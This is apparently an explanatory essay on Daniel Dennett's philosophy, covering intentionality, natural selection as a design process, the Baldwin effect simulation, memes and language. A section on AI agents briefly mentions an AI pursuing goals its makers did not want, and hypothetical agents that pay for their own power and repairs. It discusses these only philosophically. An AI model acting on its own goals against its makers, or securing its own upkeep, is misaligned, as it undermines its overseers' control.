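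Fred Dretske agreed that the functions we assign to machines give them only borrowed meaning. But he thought a creature's states could acquire functions of their own through learning. An animal that repeatedly meets a certain thing may develop an internal state whose function is to indicate that thing, though nobody assigned it that function. He told Dennett that we could create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. So he would probably have said that the survival robot had meanings of its own after days or years of service. He denied that artefacts can have only borrowed meaning, and he also rejected Dennett's claim that our own meanings are borrowed.

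Fodor objected that Dretske has to separate a learning period, in which a state is still acquiring its meaning, from a later period in which the creature can misuse it, although no clear point divides the two. Dennett objected that natural selection also works by trial and error, only over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo has learned nothing yet, but there is a reason why it rolls the other eggs out of the nest. If learning can give a state a meaning during one life, Dennett saw no reason why selection could not do so over the history of a species. Dretske accepted that his view rules out innate concepts and beliefs. He could also point out that the chick has no idea why it is rolling the eggs, whereas a human murderer may know exactly what he is doing. Dennett agreed that this is a vast difference, but thought that there are many cases in between.

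Dennett took much of his account of function from Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). For Millikan, a thing's *proper function* is roughly what its ancestors did that explains why they were copied. A deformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts spread by pumping. She agreed with Dennett that we have no special access to the meaning of our thoughts, and that our purposes come from a process that had no purpose. But she treats functions as historical facts, whether or not anyone discovers them. She therefore accepts that meaning depends on selection, and rejects only his final inference that meaning is sometimes indeterminate as a result.

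The two views differ over a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly", but right if it means "small dark thing moving", in which case the mistake comes later. On Millikan's approach, the meaning depends on what made such signals useful to the frog's ancestors. They were useful when the small dark thing was food, so the signal is wrong about the pellet. This is a better answer than saying that we can choose what the signal means.

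In another of Dennett's examples, history determines the meaning less exactly. Many animals, from fish to people, have special wiring that responds to left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. The signal therefore means roughly that someone is looking at you. But whoever is looking may be a predator, a rival or a mate, and noticing any of them would have helped, so this history doesn't require the signal to mean "predator" instead of "predator, rival or mate". Millikan is probably right that selection settles more questions about meaning than Dennett allowed, but it doesn't settle them as precisely as Fodor and Dretske wanted.

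### Whether AI agents only borrow their goals

The argument about derived intentionality has returned in discussions of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) argues that the answer depends on whether agents have their own goals. A natural answer is that they don't, because people built every agent and gave it something to do. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, likewise treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside.

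The philosopher Nicholas Shea defended a version of this view in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (November 2026). He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that people impose these purposes on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this is true even of an AI system that starts pursuing goals its makers did not want. Unlike Searle, he doesn't base his argument on what organisms have in their heads. He expects that AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and already sees "tiny hints" of this.

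Dennett's robot is a good answer to the simplest form of the argument. If an agent's goals weren't its own just because someone else's purposes explain its existence, our goals wouldn't be our own either, since our genes' survival explains ours. It also doesn't seem to matter if people did the selecting. Farmers have bred hens for their eggs over many generations, but a hungry hen still wants food for herself.

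A defender of the argument can reply that the hen also differs from an AI agent in that she keeps herself alive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats this as the main difference. It claims that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because they don't produce their own components and have no drive to maintain themselves. Users' demands, rather than the need to survive in a dangerous world, have selected them. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system whose own organisation generates its norms from one whose apparent goal was assigned by an observer or designer. Today's machines still depend mostly on something outside them for their repair, their goals and the interpretation of what they do.

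Dennett's argument doesn't refute this version, which concerns what a system does to keep itself going, not who made it. His survival robot looks for energy and avoids damage, so it is much closer to a hen than to an agent that runs in a data centre where people pay for the electricity and replace broken parts. Dennett's argument shows that a machine could have goals in the same sense that we do, but not that any existing agent has them. To find out whether any do, we need evidence about how agents act when their instructions conflict or don't cover the situation.

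It also doesn't settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts routinely infer intent or attribute it for practical purposes such as assigning blame, and that the law has never treated it as a simple report on what is in someone's mind. A court could therefore hold a company responsible for what its agent did without deciding whose goal the agent was pursuing.

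On the view that self-maintenance is what matters, the answer should change if engineers build agents that earn money for their own electricity and order their own repairs. Unlike a hen's body, such an agent would still not make its own parts, so *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* would presumably deny it inherent values. Dennett's robot might not make its own parts either. But if it could plan for a century, bargain with its rivals and abandon the sleeper for another cause, it would be hard to explain why making its own parts should decide whether those plans were its own.

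## Evolution and the difference between cranes and skyhooks

Dennett held that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, which has no thoughts of its own. For this to be true, natural selection must be able to do a designer's work without understanding it. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) set out to show that it can.

### Design before mind

Before Darwin, Western thinkers commonly arranged the world in levels, which Dennett called the Cosmic Pyramid. God was at the top, followed by mind, design, order, chaos and nothing. Order is mere regularity, like the motions of the planets, while design is order that serves a purpose, as the parts of an eye serve seeing. Each level depended on the ones above it, so wherever people found design, they inferred a mind that had produced it. The philosopher John Locke thought he could prove that matter alone could never produce a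 mind. David Hume saw faults in this kind of reasoning but couldn't think of another explanation he could take seriously.

Dennett kept one part of the argument from design. He agreed that anyone who finds a watch on a heath is right to conclude that a lot of work went into it, and that living things also contain a great deal of design that has to be explained. For example, no engineer can build a machine that turns scrambled eggs back into whole ones, but a hen that eats scrambled eggs will lay whole ones.

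Darwin denied that only a mind could do the work of design. Natural selection spreads that work over a huge number of generations and keeps each improvement, so later generations don't have to make it again. Minds arrive late in this process and are among its most elaborate products. An anonymous critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett thought the critic had understood Darwin exactly, and he adopted the phrase.

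The old view also led to a regress like that of the little readers in the head. If it takes a greater intelligence to make a lesser one, then God needs a maker too, and so does God's maker. Some of Darwin's religious supporters, such as the American botanist Asa Gray, suggested that God had designed the process of evolution and left it to run. Darwin wrote to Gray in 1860 that he was inclined to see everything as resulting from "designed laws". This view is compatible with all the evidence about hens and eyes, but it doesn't explain the lawgiver's intelligence.

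### A procedure that needs no understanding

Darwin argued that if the members of a species differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and more are born than can survive, then any differences that help individuals survive and reproduce will tend to become more common. The Scottish naturalist Patrick Matthew had published the same idea in 1831, in the appendix to a book on timber for ships. He thought it so obvious that he hardly considered it a discovery.

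Dennett compared such arguments to the advice to buy low and sell high. Anyone who follows it will get rich, but nobody can tell in time whether they are following it. Darwin's book is long because he had to show, with hundreds of examples, that his conditions hold in nature.

Dennett called natural selection an *algorithm*, meaning a procedure with simple steps that is guaranteed to produce a certain kind of result. Long division, for example, works equally well in pencil or in skywriting, and each step is simple enough for a machine to carry out. Dennett illustrated the guaranteed result with a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people pair off and the loser of each toss drops out, then after ten rounds one person will have won ten tosses in a row. Winning takes no skill, and no one can predict who the winner will be. In the same way, natural selection can reliably produce well-adapted creatures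 without being bound to produce human beings.

Unlike a tournament, which always has a winner, natural selection guarantees adaptation only where useful variation occurs. A species whose members happen not to vary in any useful way may die out. Natural selection also doesn't guarantee how quickly adaptation will happen. Many of Darwin's critics accepted that natural selection occurs but doubted that it could have done so much in the time available.

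### Cranes that build cranes

The word "skyhook" seems to have begun as a joke. In 1915, a pilot whose commander told him to stay in place for another hour replied that his machine was not fitted with skyhooks. Dennett uses "skyhook" for something that puts mind first, an exception to the rule that all design ultimately comes from mindless mechanism. A crane must demonstrably speed up natural selection locally and must itself demonstrably be a product of natural selection.

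Builders sometimes use a small crane to put up a larger one, and Dennett thought evolution had often worked like this. Sex was one of his examples of a crane, because good combinations of genes can arise much faster in a species that mixes the genes of two parents than in one whose members copy themselves. But this can't be why sex first spread. A parent that reproduces sexually passes on only half its genes to each offspring, and faster evolution in the distant future doesn't offset that immediate disadvantage. Sex must have had some quicker benefit, and biologists have proposed several. So a process can be a crane without having arisen because it speeds up evolution.

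Another of Dennett's examples is genetic engineering. Engineers use foresight and can produce organisms that ordinary breeding never would. Their work still counts as a crane if their minds evolved, but it would depend on a skyhook if God had specially created the human mind. So Dennett did not object to explaining design by intelligence, as long as something simpler could explain the intelligence.

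Dennett also used this distinction to separate two kinds of *reductionism*, the attempt to explain complicated things by simpler ones. A good reductionist explains everything without skyhooks, while a greedy reductionist tries to do without cranes as well. For example, it is true that Deep Blue's moves are only electrons obeying the laws of physics, but someone who thinks this leaves nothing to explain about how the program searches and scores positions is being greedy. Dennett considered Skinner a greedy reductionist because Skinner hoped to explain all intelligent behaviour by a single simple kind of learning. Dennett joked that nobody would try to compare Keats and Shelley "from the Molecular Point of View".

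### Twenty switches and a thousand guesses

Dennett's most interesting crane is the *Baldwin effect*. James Mark Baldwin, an American psychologist, accepted Darwin's theory but was unhappy that it gave minds such a small part in evolution. In 1896, he proposed that what animals learn can guide the evolution of their species, even though their offspring don't inherit what they learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a computer simulation to show how this could happen.

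Each organism in the simulation has a brain with 20 possible connections, and one gene for each. A gene of type 1 makes the connection and a gene of type 0 leaves it out. A gene of type ? installs a switch, which the organism can open or close during its life. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to wire the brain, and only one of them is useful. For simplicity, this report takes it to be the one with all 20 connections. An organism with 19 of them does no better than an organism with none, so without learning, selection can't favor organisms that are close to the good wiring. Dennett compared the one good wiring to a telephone pole in a desert.

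According to *How to Shift Bias*, the population has 1,000 organisms. In the first generation, each gene has a one in two chance of being ?, and a one in four chance each of being 0 or 1. Every organism gets up to 1,000 guesses, and in each guess it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the good wiring, it keeps it and stops guessing. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the rule for its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent:

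fitness = 1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of guesses it has left. An organism born with the good wiring has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a randomly chosen point and from the other parent after it.

A single 0 ruins an organism's chances, because it has no switch there to close. An organism with no 0s only has to find the right setting of its switches, and the fitness rule shows how much it gains from having fewer of them:

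| Switches left open | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | almost certain | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | no guess needed | 20 |

Learning surrounds the single fitness peak with a slope of gradually increasing fitness. Each time a 1 (a setting fixed correctly by the genes) replaces a ? (a setting left to learning), the number of combinations the organism might have to try halves, so it is likely to succeed sooner and have more children. Its children inherit the 1s and ?s but not the settings it learned, so they have to start guessing again. Because organisms with more 1s tend to have more children, 1s become more common in the next generation.

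The process starts slowly. The chance that an organism in the first generation has no 0s is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so about three in a thousand should have none. These will have 13 open switches on average. The chance that at least one organism in the first generation finds the good wiring is about 43%. If none does, all the organisms are equally fit, and mating reshuffles their genes for another try. Once one succeeds, the process moves quickly. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s have disappeared by about the twentieth generation.

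Selection depends only on how soon each organism happens to succeed. No organism knows which genes it has, and nothing compares them with the good wiring. Yet to someone who saw only the genes, the species would seem to be heading for a goal, because it collects 1s that would be worthless without the rest. Hinton and Nowlan compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack while somebody tells you when you are getting close. The organisms do look ahead in a small way, by blindly trying out wirings they were not born with.

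The simulation takes for granted that an organism can recognise the good wiring when it finds it. Without this ability, the organism would go on guessing and lose the wiring. Hinton and Nowlan point out that the ability must have existed before the Baldwin effect could begin. It is a small loan of intelligence, and to repay it for a real animal, a biologist would have to explain how earlier selection produced something that registers success, such as the relief of hunger.

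The effect does not depend on learning, as Houghton shows with a similar simulation of 1,024 organisms whose genes are all 0s and 1s and which can't learn. At each step they form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. At the start, 30% of the genes are 1s, so about one group in 256 succeeds. Selection rewards all the members of a successful group equally, however many 1s each has. The average number of 1s still rises quickly from 6 to 16 and then slowly towards 20. Baldwin had wanted to find a role for the mind in evolution, but cooperation among organisms without minds can have the same effect, because it too rewards incomplete sets of genes.

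### Checking the result

Hinton and Nowlan noticed that the ?s never disappear. They explained this by saying that an organism with only a few ?s can set them correctly in a few guesses, so it would gain little from having the right genes instead. This is true of an organism with two or three ?s, but in Houghton's account about 45% of the genes, or nine out of twenty, remain ?s. *How to Shift Bias* gives an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, which matches the fitness rule's value for nine ?s. Such an organism uses about 440 guesses, and one with eight ?s would be nearly a third fitter. A more likely explanation is that the simulation has no mutation. The first successful organisms have so many descendants that some of their ?s spread to everyone, and after that no child can be born with a 1 in those places.

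Hinton and Nowlan correctly stress that their simulation needs far fewer organisms than the million or so possible wirings, since 50 generations of 1,000 make 50,000. But each organism can make 1,000 guesses, which allows up to 50 million guesses in all. They claim that a guess can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism, and takes much less effort. Santos and colleagues found that a population without learning needs about 100,000 organisms in each generation to evolve the good wiring about as fast. By that measure, ten guesses are worth one organism. This makes guessing less useful than Hinton and Nowlan claim, but it still saves effort for any animal that can make ten guesses more easily than it can raise one offspring.

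The most serious criticism concerns their statement that evolution without learning "never solved" the problem. They argued that even if an organism were born with all 20 connections, mating would break up the combination, so the organism would have fewer than one equally good child on average. The biologist John Maynard Smith repeated the argument in *Nature*, and for many years nobody seems to have checked it.

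Santos and colleagues calculated that the perfect combination should double in the next generation rather than vanish. The perfect organism is 20 times as fit as the others, so it will be the first parent in about 20 matings. If its mate supplies only the last gene, that gene will be a 1 half the time. If the mate supplies the last two, both will be 1s a quarter of the time, and so on. Averaged over the 19 places where the genes can change from one parent's to the other's, the chance of a perfect child is about 1 in 19, so 20 matings give slightly more than one perfect child. The organism will also be the second parent about as often, which brings the average to about two perfect children.

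They then ran the simulation 100 times without learning, and in 14 of the runs the good wiring took over the population within 150 generations. This is about the expected rate. Only one wiring in a million is good, so a population of a thousand random organisms should include it about once every thousand generations, or in roughly one of every seven runs of 150 generations. If Hinton and Nowlan tried only a few runs, they could easily have seen none succeed. With a population of about 10,000, evolution without learning succeeded almost every time.

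Learning still helps in the case Hinton and Nowlan chose, but Santos and colleagues point out that it helps so much because the model's parameters are well matched. Half the genes start as ?s, so an average organism has ten switches, which can be set in 1,024 ways, and it gets 1,000 guesses. If the brain had 30 connections and the organisms still had 1,000 guesses, even a very large population of learners would need more than a thousand generations.

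Searching for one needle in a haystack is also an unusual problem. Hinton and Nowlan admitted that the effect is of little interest if the fitness landscape already has gentle slopes for selection to climb, and that nobody knows how often it does. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Giles Mayley later found the effect in simulations with many fitness peaks of different heights, which are a better model of real organisms.

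Evidence for the Baldwin effect in nature is scarce. Biologists have to find a species that first coped with a new situation by learning or some other flexible response, and later came to inherit what its ancestors had acquired. Two biologists suggested that small birds called dark-eyed juncos had settled on the coast of California partly because they could adjust their breeding season. Santos and colleagues object that nobody had shown that the new breeding season had become hereditary. Dennett wrote in 1991 that, thanks to the Baldwin effect, species can "pretest" designs through the explorations of individuals. Santos and colleagues call this misleading, because it treats as established something that still lacks good evidence after more than a century.

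The simulation shows that the Baldwin effect is possible and needs no skyhook. It is less certain that the effect is a crane by Dennett's definition, because a crane must demonstrably speed up evolution, and so far the effect has done so only in some simulations.

### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Biologists often talk about evolution as if it were a clever engineer. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, named a rule after his colleague Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." Dennett thought that biology could not do without this way of talking. He used the term *free-floating rationale* for a reason why a creature has some feature or behaves in some way that neither the creature nor anyone else has ever had in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, and the free-floating rationale is that it will get more food.

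One of Dennett's later examples was a gazelle leaping high while a predator chases it. This seems to waste energy. A common explanation is that only a strong gazelle can leap like this and still escape, so the predator will do better to chase a different one. Neither animal has to understand this. If gazelles that leapt escaped more often, and predators that gave up on them caught more food elsewhere, both habits would spread.

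Dennett was taking the intentional stance towards natural selection itself, which has no beliefs or foresight. One may doubt whether he was entitled to, but he had allowed the same for the chess computer, where the stance is justified if it gives predictions that could fail. The explanation of the leaping gazelle implies that weak gazelles should leap less and that predators should turn away from the ones that leap, and biologists can test both predictions by observation.

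We can also learn something from the reason that we could not learn from a full record of births and deaths. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, from different ancestors and through different genetic changes. A complete history of each case would not show what they have in common, which is that seeing helps an animal. The Martians who followed every particle on Wall Street similarly missed what the many ways to order 500 shares have in common.

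This way of talking can mislead us about how sex began. Sex did not begin because it would make the species evolve faster later, although a far-sighted engineer might well introduce it for that reason. We can see the mistake only by asking which organisms left more offspring at the time. A free-floating rationale is therefore legitimate if someone could in principle replace it with a history in which each step depended on the success of organisms that already existed. Such a history is easy to imagine for the gazelle, though imagining it does not show that it happened.

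### How much selection explains

*Adaptationism* is the view that most features of living things exist because selection favoured them. Its best-known critic was Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard. In 1979, he and the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew a comparison with St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the curved triangular spaces between the arches that support the dome. They said that the spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, and that somebody later found a use for them. They compared biologists who find a purpose in everything to a visitor who sees how well the mosaics fit and thinks the architect made the spaces to hold them. Many features of organisms may also have begun as by-products and become useful later.

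Dennett replied that builders had several ways to join a dome to arches, and that those in Venice may have chosen their method because it gave them good surfaces for mosaics. He may be right about Venice, but that would show only that a supposed by-product can turn out to have a purpose. Some features clearly are by-products. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and we needn't suppose that redness helped our ancestors.

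Dennett's better argument was that biologists find by-products and constraints by looking for purposes first. An engineer who takes apart a rival's machine assumes that each part does something useful, and learns most from the parts that seem badly made, because they show the limits the designer worked within. Dennett gave the same defence of treating people as rational and then correcting for their mistakes. The argument is open to the same suspicion that Skinner had about folk psychology, because an ingenious biologist can always think of another purpose if the first fails to fit.

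The geneticist H. Allen Orr made points similar to Gould's in a critical review of the book. Geneticists can reduce the danger by calculating what would happen without the supposed cause. For example, they can work out how a gene would spread by chance alone and compare this with what they observe. Santos and colleagues did something similar when they ran Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning. Until then, learning had seemed the only possible explanation. Dennett's advice to look for a purpose is a good way to get hypotheses, but it does not replace such tests.

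Gould also stressed the role of accident in evolution, and thought that if we could replay the history of life from the beginning, the results would be very different. Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, agreed with Dennett that Gould offered no evidence for this. Dennett suggested looking for evidence in computer simulations of evolving creatures, which we can restart as often as we like. Mitchell, who works on such simulations, thought they were still much too primitive to settle the matter.

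Jerry Fodor made a more radical objection. He asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In the Arctic, a white bear has both features. A breeder could select for just one, because she can have it in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which feature it selects for, and that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why creatures have the features they do.

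The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that helps to answer this. It contains balls of several sizes and colours, and a series of sieves. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so after a good shake only green balls reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, not because they are green, since a small red ball would get there too. The sieves can select for size without any intention. Similarly, polar bears benefit from matching the snow rather than from whiteness itself, since a white bear on dark ground would be easy to see. In Dennett's example, the heart likewise spread because it pumps, not because it makes noise.

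Fodor is right about cases in which nothing in the history of a species could have distinguished between two descriptions of what selection favoured. Dennett accepted such cases, as he had with the meanings of thoughts. We can still explain why the bears are white. Their ancestors caught more seals because the seals failed to see them coming, and this is true however finely we describe what selection favoured.

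### Applying the word fairly

Dennett accused Gould of searching for skyhooks. Mitchell thinks this charge is unfounded, because accidents and constraints on how bodies develop are compatible with a mindless process. She suggests that the two men may only have disagreed about what "skyhook" means. She has a similar doubt about Dennett's charge against the linguist Noam Chomsky. She also objects that Dennett discussed Gould's politics and supposed religious feelings, and even mentioned that Gould did not use a computer for writing.

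By Dennett's own definition, Mitchell is right about Gould. An asteroid that destroys one group of animals and spares another changes the course of evolution, but it isn't a skyhook, because it isn't a mind and designs nothing. It isn't a crane either, because natural selection did not produce it. Many things that affect evolution are neither. If Dennett counts every limit on the power of selection as a skyhook, he is just using the word for explanations he dislikes.

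The word "skyhook" could still serve as a test if people applied it in the same way to explanations they like. The first question is whether the supposed source of design has to foresee anything or tell good designs from bad ones. If it doesn't, as with Gould's asteroids, it can't be a skyhook, though it may be a poor explanation for other reasons. If it does, the next question is where it got that ability. Only someone who holds that nothing simpler *could* have produced the ability is relying on a skyhook. Someone who can show how something simpler produced it is not, and neither is someone who doesn't know yet, though he still has to explain it.

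The later view of Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, fails this test because he came to believe that evolution could not account for human consciousness and that the forces that control matter must be products of mind. Baldwin believed that consciousness runs through all of nature, but the Baldwin effect passes because a device that guesses at random and stops when it succeeds can replace the conscious animal he had in mind. Dennett's own theory has a gap. Natural selection works only on things that already copy themselves, so it cannot explain how the first of them arose. Dennett had to assume that this has a mindless explanation, which he thought chemists would find.

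Showing that an explanation relies on a skyhook does not show that it is false. Dennett admitted that biologists who meet a strong objection to natural selection often assume the objection must have an answer, because they can't imagine what else could have produced the design. He thought this was reasonable, since they then look for the answer and have usually found it. Darwin also said that his theory would "absolutely break down" if someone found a complex organ that could not have formed by many small modifications.

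It is harder to say what would count as evidence *for* a skyhook. Suppose biologists discovered that somebody had edited an animal's genes millions of years ago. This would prove that a mind had designed part of the animal, but the editors might have evolved on another planet, and then their work would be a crane. To establish a skyhook, the biologists would also have to show that nothing simpler could have produced the editors, and it is not clear what discovery could show that. Dennett's claim that there are no skyhooks is therefore more like a rule never to stop asking where a designer came from than a finding of biology.

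## The human mind as a product of evolution and culture

An engineer can foresee that a bridge will hold and explain why. If there are no skyhooks, this ability must have come from processes that foresaw and understood nothing. Dennett thought that natural selection built brains that could do many things without understanding them, and that culture then filled those brains with tools that made understanding possible. Some critics accept much of this account but think it leaves out what it is like to have a mind.

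### Adding without knowing what a number is

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett paired Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing. When Turing published his idea of a computing machine in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and many of them had degrees in mathematics. Turing saw that someone could do their work without knowing what arithmetic is.

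Suppose a paper tape carries three strokes, a plus sign and two more strokes. A machine reads the tape one symbol at a time from the left until it reaches the plus sign, which it replaces with a stroke. It then moves right until it finds a blank, goes back one place, erases the stroke there and stops. The tape now carries five strokes. These rules let the machine add any two positive whole numbers, although they refer only to strokes, blanks and a plus sign.

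Dennett used the phrase *competence without comprehension* for the ability to do something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. Turing's machine runs without understanding, but a critic can reply that Turing himself knew arithmetic and chose the rules. Dennett therefore also needed Darwin, because natural selection can design things without understanding them. One of his examples was the sieve with which a caddis fly larva catches food in water. It resembles a lobster trap, but only the trap had an inventor, who explained its features in a patent application.

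Watching the work may not show whether the worker understands it. Dennett imagined a child who copies a weaverbird's nest, weaving the same pieces of grass in the same order. On film, the two processes would seem the same. But the bird apparently relies on separate routines, each with only the information it needs, like spies who know only their own part of a mission. This works well when the surroundings are predictable, but otherwise it is better for the parts to share information, like commandos who all know the plan and can improvise when something goes wrong.

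Dennett told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences. This reverses the usual view that understanding comes first and ability follows, which is why we look down on drill and rote learning. He also thought comprehension comes in degrees. The claim that a simple device understands nothing becomes less convincing as the device becomes able to do more. The adding machine shows that a system can have a skill without understanding it, but Dennett needed a longer explanation of how skills combine to produce understanding.

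### From blind trial to borrowed tools

Dennett's story, which he admitted was greatly oversimplified, has four kinds of creature, each of which finds good behaviour by generating possibilities and testing them. The mouse choosing between two holes can illustrate the first three.

In a *Darwinian creature*, the genes fix the behaviour. Suppose cats usually wait on the left, and some mice are born to turn left and others to turn right. The cats eat more of the mice that turn left, so more of the next generation turn right, although no mouse has learned anything. A *Skinnerian creature* tries different actions during its life and repeats the ones that bring a reward. This is faster than selection over generations, but a mouse that turns left on its first try may be eaten before it can learn to turn right.

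A *Popperian creature* tests actions in its head before it tries them. Dennett took the name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". A Popperian mouse can reject the left-hand hole without going near it. To do so, it needs information about cats and holes, in a form that makes bad actions look bad. Dennett warned against imagining this information as a small copy of the world, with a little hot stove that would burn a little finger. He thought that mammals, birds, reptiles and fish were all Popperian to some extent, and that any purely Skinnerian creatures were probably simple invertebrates.

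A *Gregorian creature* also borrows tools that others have designed. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors makes its user more intelligent, because its design contains the results of other people's thinking. Some groups of chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while others live among termites and never discover this food. Gregory thought words were the most important tools. Dennett asked his readers to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, which they could do at once because he had given them the words. He wondered whether a chimpanzee that knew about men, ropes and dustbins could ever imagine the same scene, and thought that experiments could settle the question.

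Words also let people examine their mistakes. Chimpanzees may well form views about what other chimpanzees want or believe, but they can't ask one another for reasons. Scientists go further and publish their mistakes so that others can correct them. Dennett thought it misleading to compare human and chimpanzee brains on anatomy alone, because each human brain benefits from the work of millions of others.

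The ladder makes the gap between a mouse and an engineer look less mysterious, because each kind of creature keeps the abilities of the one before and adds a better way of testing. But it describes what a brain needs to do without explaining how nerve cells do it. Saying that a mouse rejects an action in its head assumes that something in there can tell a bad action from a good one. This still takes some intelligence for granted, though less than assuming an engineer would. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the ladder inspired a series of robot experiments that ended with storytelling robots called Storybots. Building such machines is one way to find out how much of the assumed intelligence can be explained by simpler mechanisms.

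### Ideas that people copy

A Gregorian creature gets its tools from culture, and Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that culture also evolves by natural selection. He used the word *meme* for anything people copy from one another, such as a tune, a fashion or a way of building arches. People copy memes with variations, and some versions spread more widely than others, so Dawkins thought Darwin's argument applied to memes as well as to genes. Dennett adopted the idea and made it central to *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017).

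A meme has no fixed size. Three notes are usually too few to make a recognisable tune, but people who have never heard of Beethoven know the first four notes of his Fifth Symphony. A meme also doesn't have to benefit the people who copy it. Dennett once caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a song he thought dismal. Some ideas can spread whether or not they are true. Chain letters survive because they contain threats against anyone who breaks the chain, and a believer in a conspiracy can take the lack of evidence as proof of the conspirators' power.

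Memes can also explain useful customs that nobody understands. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book, describes people in eastern Australia in the nineteenth century who made flour from the tough, seed-like parts of a fern. Only a few steps in their long recipe, such as mixing the flour with ash, made it digestible, and nobody in the group knew which steps these were. Their genes did not contain the recipe, and no cook could have worked out all the reasons for it. If people who left out the ash fell ill, and others copied the healthier cooks, a good recipe could develop without anyone understanding why it worked.

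This kind of evolution needs accurate copying because mistakes otherwise accumulate faster than selection can remove them. Dennett thought words were the best example of memes because each language builds them from a small set of sounds. A listener who hears a word in a strange accent will normally repeat it in their own, so small differences don't build up. People can even pass on a saying or a formula correctly without understanding it.

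People later began to design memes on purpose. In an essay for Edge, Dennett compared Johann Sebastian Bach to an animal breeder. For his chorale cantatas, Bach chose hymn tunes that congregations had hummed for generations, then wrote variations that strengthened their best features. He understood far more about music than the Australian cooks did about ash, but he too built on something that already worked.

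The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people create too much of culture deliberately for natural selection to explain it. Dennett answered that many cases fall between blind selection and intelligent design. They differ in how much people understand, how much they search at random and how much anyone directs the change. The pronunciation of a word may drift without anyone noticing, whereas a mathematician who proves a theorem usually knows what she is looking for. The discovery by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel that some brain cells detect lines falls in between. It depended on an accidental crack in one of their glass slides, but they understood what they had found.

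This is a good answer to anyone who thinks culture must be either all design or all selection. But it also agrees with much of Pinker's view, because natural selection explains less as people better understand what they are doing.

Other critics deny that people copy memes accurately enough. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, give the example of a student who has not copied what she saw, because her teacher misspelled a word and she wrote it correctly in her notes. Dennett replied that she recognised and reproduced the word, and that such corrections keep words stable. *Mental Evolution* points out that this works only where people agree about what counts as the same thing. They mostly agree about spelling but not about fashion, where a style may spread through a series of accidents instead of by selection.

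The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Tim Lewens argue that a meme must produce its own copies. If you hear a song in a café, identify it with an app and buy it, your copy comes from the studio recording and not from what you heard. Dennett was willing to count this as the spread of a meme. *Mental Evolution* argues that he uses the word so broadly that his theory is hard to tell from that of Richerson and Boyd, who reject the word "meme". The theory works best for cases like the fern recipe, where people copy faithfully and understand little. Dennett himself doubted in 1995 that anyone could turn memes into a rigorous science.

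Another objection is that Dennett removed the designer from nature and then brought him back in human form. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* takes issue with his comparison of a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks much like one. Dennett said that the architect, Antoni Gaudí, planned the church, whereas no termite planned the mound. Yet he also said that Gaudí's brain was rather like a termite colony. These claims are consistent, because he objected only to foresight that nothing simpler could produce. But he still has to explain how a colony of nerve cells can plan a church, and his explanation relies heavily on language.

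### Whether language was selected for

Noam Chomsky argued that children learn to speak so quickly, and from so little evidence, that they must be born with most of the structure of language. In his view, they only have to set a few switches to become speakers of English or Chinese. In 1995 Dennett thought this was much closer to the truth than what Chomsky's opponents believed, but he disagreed with Chomsky about where the inborn structure had come from.

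Dennett had assumed that if children did not learn this structure, biologists would have to explain how human ancestors had acquired it. He eventually realised that Chomsky did not expect natural selection to explain it. Chomsky wrote in 1972 that people could safely attribute the structure to natural selection as long as they understood that this meant only that it had *some* natural explanation. In 1988, he suggested that a mutation might have given humans the ability to form an unlimited number of sentences, and that other features of language might follow from physical laws that apply to any sufficiently complex brain.

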